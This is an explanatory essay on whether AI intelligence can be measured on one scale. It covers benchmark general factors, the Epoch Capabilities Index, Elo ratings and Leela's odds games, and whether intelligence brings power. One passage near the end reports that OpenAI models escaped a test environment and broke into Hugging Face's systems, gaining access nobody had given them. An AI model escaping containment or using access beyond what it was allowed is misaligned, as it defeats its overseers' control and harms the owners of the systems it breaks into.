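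Like g, this factor describes differences within a group, not how well any model performs. It is therefore different from "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which many people use to mean an AI system that matches humans across most kinds of cognitive work. A group of very weak models could have a strong general factor, while a single model would have none, even if it were superhuman.

### How strong the factor is

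Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates and kept 591. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance.

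The models resembled people less closely in their narrower abilities than in the general factor. Ilić and Gignac had expected four broad abilities like those in the human hierarchy, but fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. The data supported only one factor besides the general one, and it combined reading with specialised knowledge.

The correlations are high partly because chance affects AI scores less than human scores. Half of the tests had 300 or more questions, and a model does not get tired or lose concentration. The typical reliability was 0.97, whereas Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the parts of a human IQ test at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting the human correlations for a reliability of 0.80 would raise them to between 0.56 and 0.63, which closes only part of the gap with the AI correlations. The AI tests were also more alike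 than those in a human battery. None measured spatial ability, memory or speed, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99.

The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that models' errors are often systematic. Rewording a question or changing its format can change whether a model gets it right, but a benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question. A model's scores could therefore be highly reliable on one version of a test and still change if someone rewrote the questions.

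Two later studies used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers in the same way. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether economic benchmarks, which cover paid professional work and multi-step computer tasks, measure anything that academic benchmarks do not. Four of the 12 benchmarks were economic. The first principal component explained 79 per cent of the variance, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and a few of these were the same model with different settings.

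| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Principal components | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

These percentages depend partly on the method and the number of tests, as they do for human and animal tests, so they do not show that one group of models has a stronger general factor than another. In a principal component analysis, 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73, the figure Ilić and Gignac found, would give about 75 per cent, close to Zhu's figure. Twelve human tests with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 would give 50 to 54 per cent.

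The factor is useful for prediction. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent, but the improvement disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. One number therefore contains most of the information in the other benchmarks about how a model will do on a new one, at least when the new benchmark resembles some of the others.

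### One factor or several

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a single benchmark. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance, though a standard statistical check supported keeping five factors. The largest factor also seemed to partly reflect model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns during training). When Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

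Kearns then included size in the factor model, and two factors of similar strength replaced the dominant one, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. A version without size produced almost the same split. Both versions used a transformation that stretches differences among scores near 0 or 100 per cent, so the transformation, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have removed the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation made the first factor stronger. The strength of a general factor can thus depend on the units researchers use for the scores.

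*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues fitted six possible structures and checked how well each predicted answers they had held back. With a single general factor, the predictions gave a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one 90 per cent of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95 per cent. Six unrelated abilities with no general factor predicted individual answers equally well, but fitted the correlations between questions worst of the six structures. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer a general factor plus benchmark-specific ones, although even this structure left some correlations between questions unexplained.

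The specific factors matter most when comparing models of similar strength. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on a test of instruction-following than their general ability implied, and tended to do worse on a test of informal reasoning. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for features such as who had submitted them, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed there, compared with about 90 per cent of the models in the top 10 per cent. A leaderboard can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it may not show which strong model is best.

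### Common causes that are not a general ability

Researchers know much more about what makes AI models differ than about what makes people differ, and one cause is size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. In a 2023 experiment, Google researchers tested versions of PaLM 2 with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks, and performance generally rose with size. Size is therefore a common cause of performance across tasks, but it is a resource that helps a model learn many things, not a single ability it uses in every task.

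Shared training data could also make benchmark scores correlate. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain history, chemistry and computer code. A model that absorbs more of this text will improve in all three subjects, even if it learns only a large number of separate facts and skills. This resembles Thomson's model of human intelligence, in which tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of small processes.

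Release date also affects the correlations between benchmarks, because later models are better at almost everything. Similarly, in a class of children aged six to twelve, vocabulary would correlate with running speed even if the two were unrelated among children of the same age, because older children know more words and run faster. To correct for this, Krakauer estimated the trend in each benchmark over time and measured how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance in five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations remained positive. A similar adjustment to Zhu's data cut the largest factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the uncertainty range for this change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Improvement over time seems to explain part of the general factor, although removing it may also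 remove real progress in general ability.

Laboratories can train their models for the benchmarks that customers and competitors watch. A company with the money and skill to prepare its model for one popular test can usually prepare it for the others, which would make the scores correlate. Some benchmarks are also saturated, meaning that most new models get nearly full marks. A saturated benchmark still separates new models from old ones, so it adds to the correlations in a sample that spans several years, but it shows little about how current models differ. Zhu cites a 2026 study that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated.

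These common causes do not make all scores rise together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests and tells the truth. A single factor explained only 47 per cent of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77 per cent: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context.

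Models that were better at refusing harmful requests were worse at answering harmless requests that merely sound harmful, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 on two of the benchmarks. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Part of the negative correlation is built into the tests, since one benchmark penalises the caution that others reward. Even so, models can differ in size, age and training data without producing a positive manifold. The positive manifold among tests of knowledge and reasoning gives no reason to expect that one number could also summarise a model's safety.

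### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. To find out whether such models had changed the general factor, Krakauer calculated the first component separately for four periods. The four benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

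| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. All abilities improved together while every laboratory was building larger models in much the same way. Laboratories then began to specialise, and reasoning models improved most on hard problems.

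But the 92 per cent figure comes from eight models and the 64 per cent figure from four. Small samples produce large correlations by chance. With four unrelated benchmarks and four models, the first component would explain about 60 per cent of the variance on average. The 64 per cent figure is therefore almost no evidence about whether reasoning models share a general factor, and Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

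A version with five benchmarks provides better evidence. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent among seven models from the second period to 77 per cent among seven from the third. Reasoning models can't have caused this decline, because they arrived later. It may reflect a narrower range of scores rather than specialisation. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ. A narrower range lowers correlations, as it does in studies of workers whom an employer has already selected.

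Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the factor, the five benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.24. But all five had nearly equal weight in the factor, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero. A model that does better than expected on one benchmark must then do worse than expected on others. With five benchmarks, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

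Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. This could mean that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate abilities. But these results come from only 19 models, and Krakauer's tests did not confirm a second factor in any period or in the full sample.

### Ability or achievement

Gignac and Szodorai doubt that benchmarks measure intelligence in language models, because their definition of intelligence requires novel goals. They suggest that high scores may instead show "artificial achievement", which is closer to expertise. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open and call their factor "artificial general ability".

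In people, tests of achievement can also be good tests of ability. Vocabulary is among the best indicators of g, partly because people who grow up in the same society hear a broadly similar range of words, so those who know more of them have probably learned faster. But developers train language models on vastly different amounts of text, so one model may know more than another only because it was trained on more.

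The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a way to separate ability from achievement in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for computers. In the easier version, programmers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. In the harder version, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only the algorithms it already had. Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet the harder standard, since developers are not supposed to train them on benchmark questions. But questions leak into training data, and even a new question may closely resemble old ones.

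Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that depend less on knowledge than standard benchmarks do, including puzzles like Raven's matrices. The models' overall score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but their scores on an image version of the puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With only ten models, the true correlation for the image version could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The image version may also have tested vision more than reasoning, because the best models matched or exceeded people when the tests were in text.

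Unsolved research problems are a clearer test of ability because they have no published answers to learn. AI models have now solved several such problems in mathematics, which is hard to explain as achievement alone. This is evidence about what the strongest models can do, but it does not settle whether the general factor, which describes differences across hundreds of mostly weaker models, reflects ability or the amount of training.

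### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, because the oldest models predate many of the tests and developers stop using tests that have become too easy. The index links models through the benchmarks they share. If models A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

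The statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>).

An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope were 0.1, a model 10 points more capable would score about 73 per cent, and one 20 points more capable about 88 per cent. Epoch AI explains that actual scores vary around the expected score, and that its statistical model assumes they vary less near 0 and 100 per cent. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the available results.

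Epoch fixed the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Zero has no special meaning, so GPT-5 is not 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences are meant to be comparable, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person.

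The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* correctly objects that, as with IQ, the size of the index's units depends on modelling assumptions. The equal intervals come from the curve that Epoch chose, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. But the index has an advantage over IQ because it does not depend on a model's rank in a population, so it has no fixed upper limit as long as researchers can write harder benchmarks.

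In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models with a score of 161 (ProPakistani, 2026). That was 11 points above GPT-5, which had come out ten months earlier. The best models had been improving by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which would add 12 or 13 points in ten months, so progress had continued at roughly the same pace. The comparison is approximate because Epoch may adjust the scale as it adds models and benchmarks. The score is also unrelated to IQ, and because the scale's two fixed points are AI models, the score alone does not show how a model compares with people.

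### Ten abilities scored separately

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which compares models with people directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the hierarchy psychologists use for human intelligence, chose tests for each, and scored each ability out of 10.

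| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

In the separate scores, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, so it could not learn a job over several weeks as a new employee does. An overall score can mask this weakness. Few standard benchmarks test long-term memory storage, so a general factor extracted from them would barely reflect it. The scores are from before 2026 and do not show whether newer models have the same weakness.

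Someone has to choose the weights behind the total, a problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel identify in any single score for general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally, but they warn that a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia. The list of abilities also comes from research on people. Ilić and Gignac expected their data on models to divide into the same broad abilities as human data, but it did not. The ten scores are therefore better understood as a checklist of what an educated adult can do than as a description of how models' abilities are organised.

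A checklist based on an educated adult also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, and a model that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10. The definition therefore can't measure how far a superintelligence exceeds human ability, only how far a system falls short of it.

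## Games: how much a gap in ability is worth

In a two-player game, a person and a machine can compete directly, so researchers can measure how far ahead one of them is without a test that has a maximum score. Chess has the longest record of such results. Chess players' Elo ratings are fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score against each other.

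A win is worth 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If two players have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, the first player's expected score per game is

E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

Suppose A's rating is 70 points below B's. The exponent is 70/400, or 0.175, and 10<sup>0.175</sup> is about 1.5, so A's expected score is 1/2.5, or 40 per cent. If A is 400 points below B, the exponent is 1 and the expected score is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten, so at 800 points the weaker player should score about 1 per cent. The official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), is based on a bell curve of performances and gives almost the same figures for the first two gaps, 40 and 8 per cent.

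Ratings change after each game. For most established players, the change is 20 times the difference between the actual and the expected score. A player facing someone rated 70 points higher gains 12 points for a win and loses 8 for a loss. Players whose ratings are too low therefore gain points until their expected scores match their results.

Chess beginners have Elo ratings of about 800, international masters about 2400 and most grandmasters at least 2500. The human record is 2882. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every predicted result the same. Unlike IQ, the scale has no upper limit, because a machine that beats every human can still gain points by beating other machines.

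Predictions for very large gaps are hard to check. The formula gives a player rated 1100 an expected score of about one in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549, and nobody will play enough games to test that. When FIDE updates most players' ratings, it treats any gap of more than 400 points as 400. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that it did this for the best players too until October 2025, so they gained at least 0.8 rating points from every win, however weak the opponent.

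### When one number is enough

Elo ratings work when results are transitive, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The rating gap between A and C must also equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Under the Elo formula, if A scores three points for every one of B's, and B scores three for every one of C's, then A should score nine for every one of C's.

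*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses three imaginary players to show that Elo can misrank players even when results are transitive. Suppose the first player wins 55 per cent of games against each of the others, and the second wins 95 per cent of games against the third. If each pair plays 100 games, the first player scores 55 + 55 = 110 points and the second scores 45 + 95 = 140. Elo therefore rates the second player higher, even though the first wins more often than not against both opponents. The second player is better at beating weak opponents, and a single rating can't represent that skill separately.

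Results can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied nine games and found that cycles are most common among strategies of middling strength and rare among very strong or very weak ones. A diagram with strength on the vertical axis and the number of cycles as the width therefore looks like a spinning top. Those strategies were computer-generated, but human chess has a similar shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used records of over a billion online games and found the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700, where most players are. Bertrand and colleagues found that chess was more transitive than the computer game StarCraft II.

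One number is therefore a good summary of strength in chess, especially near the top. But a highly rated machine can still have weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won nearly all its games against KataGo by luring it into a particular kind of blunder, yet human amateurs could easily beat the new program. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle.

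### Playing without a queen

Strong chess players sometimes start without some of their pieces to make a game against a weaker player more even. These handicaps, called odds, show how much material a given advantage in skill can make up for. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and each side starts with 39 points.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes games that the pseudonymous blogger titotal, whose rating was about 1100, played against Stockfish 14 with the engine handicapped in various ways. When Stockfish had no queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed some 30 more to win one, a success rate of about 2 per cent. Rooks start in the corners and usually do little until late in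 the game, so the missing rook gave titotal little advantage in the opening.

Titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. A player with 39 points of material against 30 has a 30 per cent advantage. After both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, a 50 per cent advantage, and the simpler position gives a stronger opponent fewer ways to set traps. By the Elo formula, an opponent that scores only 10 per cent against a player rated 1100 is playing at about 720. Losing its queen had lowered Stockfish's playing strength by more than 2,800 Elo points.

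The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reached a similar conclusion by calculation. It estimated that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had an Elo rating of about 3500. At roughly 200 Elo points per pawn, losing a queen would lower this to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" AlphaZero.

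But Stockfish and AlphaZero learned to play from the normal starting position, against opponents as strong as themselves. Volunteers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, specifically for handicap games. A developer who posts as Marcogio9 describes the training in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024). Leela played without a knight against a program that imitated strong human players, and so learned which positions such players find difficult. Still playing without a knight, it then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The best earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 of its games against grandmasters with the same handicap.

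| What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, 18 games | 83% |
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura, 16 games | 88% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 59 games | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166, 31 games | 71% |
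| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, or slightly less plus 1 or 2 seconds a move | Titled players, about 300 games | Over 86% |

Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, also lost a blitz match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the handicap programs. When Leela gave up its queen, Nakamura could only draw a match of bullet chess, in which each player has about a minute. By late 2025, a human needed to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. The essay's estimate of 1500 was several hundred points too low for fast games, though a grandmaster with plenty of time might still win easily.

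Many of these results come from people who chose to play Leela online, and the post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says such games probably make the program look stronger than it is. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or switch to a harder version, while those who keep losing play on out of curiosity. Leela moves quickly, and people who copy its pace play worse than usual. A commenter added that people may resign too early, because the games don't affect their ratings and they can always get a rematch.

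A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 avoided most of these problems. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the organisers offered prize money, ruled out cheating and gave the human players 90 minutes each, while Leela played at blitz speed. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably underrated, so the true figure may be higher.

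The developers also offered $300 to the first titled player to make a plus score over 30 games against Leela when it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize by beating the program 20 to 14 after a losing first day. Players were already getting an extra second per move because the early results had been so one-sided.

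### How skill makes up for material

A player who never made a mistake could beat any program that started without its queen, so skill can make up for a missing queen only if the opponent errs. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97 per cent accuracy, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents made one serious error and several small ones.

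People make fewer errors when they have longer to think. In blitz games against leading grandmasters, Leela without a rook performed at a rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's early report, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, noted that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. Without a knight, Leela won 178 of 180 bullet games and drew the other two, but its results were much less extreme in longer games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a later series at knight odds against the grandmaster Awonder Liang, in which Leela won six games, drew seven and lost one. All six wins came in the ten games with the short limit of three minutes plus two seconds a move.

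The result also depends on whether the stronger player expects errors. A chess program usually chooses a move by examining the positions that could follow, assuming that its opponent will find the best replies. When it plays without a queen, every line therefore appears to lose, and nothing in its method favors a trap that most people would fall into. Looking further ahead can even make it play worse, because it finds the correct reply to each of its own traps.

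*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this effect in games without a queen against a fixed opponent. Joshi's alternative method examines the opponent's replies only briefly, then fixes the probability of each one, including mistakes. It then keeps searching for the program's own best moves against those replies.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with the usual method | Wins when the program expects errors |
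|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual method, more searching raised the win rate to a peak of 35 per cent and then lowered it. When the program allowed for mistakes, more searching kept helping. This change added about 150 Elo points to Leela's strength against people online. Titotal's easy wins against Stockfish are therefore weak evidence of how well an equally strong program could do if it were designed to exploit a human's weaknesses.

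The value of extra material also depends on the skill of the player who has it. Titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points if the weaker player is an international master. When Kaufman was rated about 2400, he broke even against students rated about 1800 when he started without a knight, so the knight was worth about 600 points at that level. Between average eight-year-olds it is worth perhaps 50, because children lose pieces so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters.

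Some games leave little room for skill, even against a weak opponent. In noughts and crosses, anyone who learns the right replies can always get a draw, and once both players know them, more ability won't help either player win. Czarnecki and colleagues compare the richness of games by how much information players can convey through their moves before the possible outcomes narrow. Noughts and crosses allows about 5.6 bits, enough for 47 strategies to beat one another in any pattern. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, enough for a number of strategies that is 302 digits long. Most of those strategies are too weak for any sensible person to play, but the difference gives some idea of how many more ways there are to outplay someone at Go.

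Chess is far richer than noughts and crosses, but it is probably also a draw with perfect play. The best programs already draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. Extra skill gains a chess player little unless the opponent makes mistakes. Someone who thinks human affairs are richer than Go might expect skill to matter even more in them, but people sometimes have to wait months for the result of an experiment, and games have no equivalent delay.

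### How wide is the human range?

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew the "village idiot" and Einstein close together on his line of intelligence, with a chimpanzee much further back. If he is right, an AI that improves steadily should pass through the human range quickly. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates this on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. It might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

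Machines have usually taken much longer than that. AI Impacts (2020), a research project led by Katja Grace, estimated how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
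| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

The human range in chess is also wide, at more than 2,000 Elo points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives its limits as 800, for a beginner, and the record of 2882. Stockfish 14 is less than 700 points above the record, so by this measure the best human is much closer to a superhuman machine than to a beginner. But Elo points reflect the odds of winning, and they could make the gap at the top look small if the best players are already close to perfect play.

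How long machines take to cross a range of ability depends on how fast they improve as well as how wide the range is. Chess programs improved gradually as computers got faster and programmers found better methods. Go programs also improved slowly for decades, but their final rise to champion level was quick. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone advantage to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaZero later went from random moves to superhuman chess in less than 24 hours of training. That training relied on decades of earlier research and 44 million practice games, so its short duration doesn't show that the whole project was quick.

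Human scores in chess also reflect practice. Champions have usually studied the game since childhood, while a beginner may have played for a week. A beginner born with the same brain as the champion would still lose every game. A wide range of performance is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that human brains differ little in design. The student who learned to repeat back 106 digits greatly widened the range of human digit spans without getting a different kind of brain.

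Grace also suggests that similar brains could perform very differently because harmful mutations arise in every generation and some impair thinking. Breaking a random part can make a machine worse, but the drop in performance doesn't tell us how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. The gap between an average person and Einstein may therefore be a poor guide to how much work engineers would need to do to get from one level to the other.

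Alexander suggests that the human brain may be badly suited to chess, much as a powerful computer would be slow at arithmetic if it had to use a calculator built inside a video game. If so, people would differ widely in how much of their ability they could apply to the task. He also points out that a machine can spend years within the human range because it is superhuman at some parts of a task and weak at others. For example, people could still find positions that computers played badly long after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

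None of this gives a general measure of the distance from an average person to Einstein. Alexander tries the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if one subtracts (5 against 2), but smaller if one divides (a factor of 3 against 5).

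A newer test showed how uneven AI models' abilities could be. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that humans could solve all the environments when the test came out, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Those models could already write software and solve hard mathematics problems.

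Deep Blue played only chess and AlphaGo played only Go, and specialists spent years building each. The models tested on ARC-AGI-3 are general-purpose systems that developers also use for programming and research. Such a system can improve at many tasks at once, so it could go from the bottom to the top of even a wide range of human ability in much less time than the old chess programs needed.

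## AI at work: when greater intelligence brings greater power

A chess program only has to choose its moves, so greater ability leads directly to better results. Most work also requires equipment, money, permission and other people's cooperation, and a machine that thinks far better than people may still have to wait for these. The power that comes with greater intelligence therefore depends partly on the kind of work.

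### The case for decisive power

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) admits that he has no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gives the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson adds AI versions of other great scientists and writers, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He expects them to become the leading intellectual force on earth, leaving people little to do except understand and apply their ideas.

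The advantage of these minds comes from speed and copying, and none of them is better than the best human minds, so the argument works even if intelligence has no common scale. Handicap chess offers some further support, since a strong program can beat titled players even when it starts without its queen. Human power over chimpanzees also offers some support, though much of that power comes from culture.

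Ability turns into power most directly in computing, where a system can act by sending instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a supposedly secure test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion by the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan, plays down the incident because OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the models to attempt advanced attacks, but the models still gained access that nobody had given them.

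Kaplan also discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours. He suspects that many were the same flaw in different forms, and he attributes the finds to fast, systematic search rather than superintelligence. He may be right about the cause, but an attacker can do as much damage with a flaw found by fast search as with one found by superintelligence.

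### Diminishing returns to intelligence

AI has so far changed the economy less than many people expected. The economist Noah Smith describes two explanations on his blog, Noahpinion. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as learning efficiency, has conjectured that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. If Teslo is right, removing the bottlenecks could make existing AI far more useful, whereas Chollet's conjecture, if correct, implies that even much more intelligent machines might add little.

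Richard Hanania, a political commentator, argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that intelligence has diminishing returns, though he says his confidence is low. His main argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023), is that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help much. For example, someone with an IQ of 120 would probably give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would improve the answer further.

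Epoch AI's curve for benchmark scores can illustrate his point. If the curve gives the chance of solving a single problem, and its slope is 1, one extra unit of ability has very different effects at different levels:

| Ability before the increase | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units below the difficulty | 2% | 5% |
| Equal to the difficulty | 50% | 73% |
| 4 units above the difficulty | 98% | 99% |

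Returns to ability eventually diminish on any one problem. But as ability rises, problems that were far too hard move into the middle row, where extra ability helps most. Whether returns diminish overall depends on how many valuable problems there are at each level of difficulty, and nobody has counted them. The lack of a clear plateau among people is weak evidence about machines, which may go far beyond the human range.

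The psychologist Steven Pinker, replying to Aaronson, gives a mathematical reason for expecting little from speed. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added component doubles the number of theories to search, a search that is a thousand times faster can cover theories with only about ten more components, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Aaronson replies that his imaginary AI has the extra speed in addition to Einstein's talent for ignoring nearly all the wrong theories. This reply works for the imaginary AI, but it implies that speed cannot replace good judgement about where to search.

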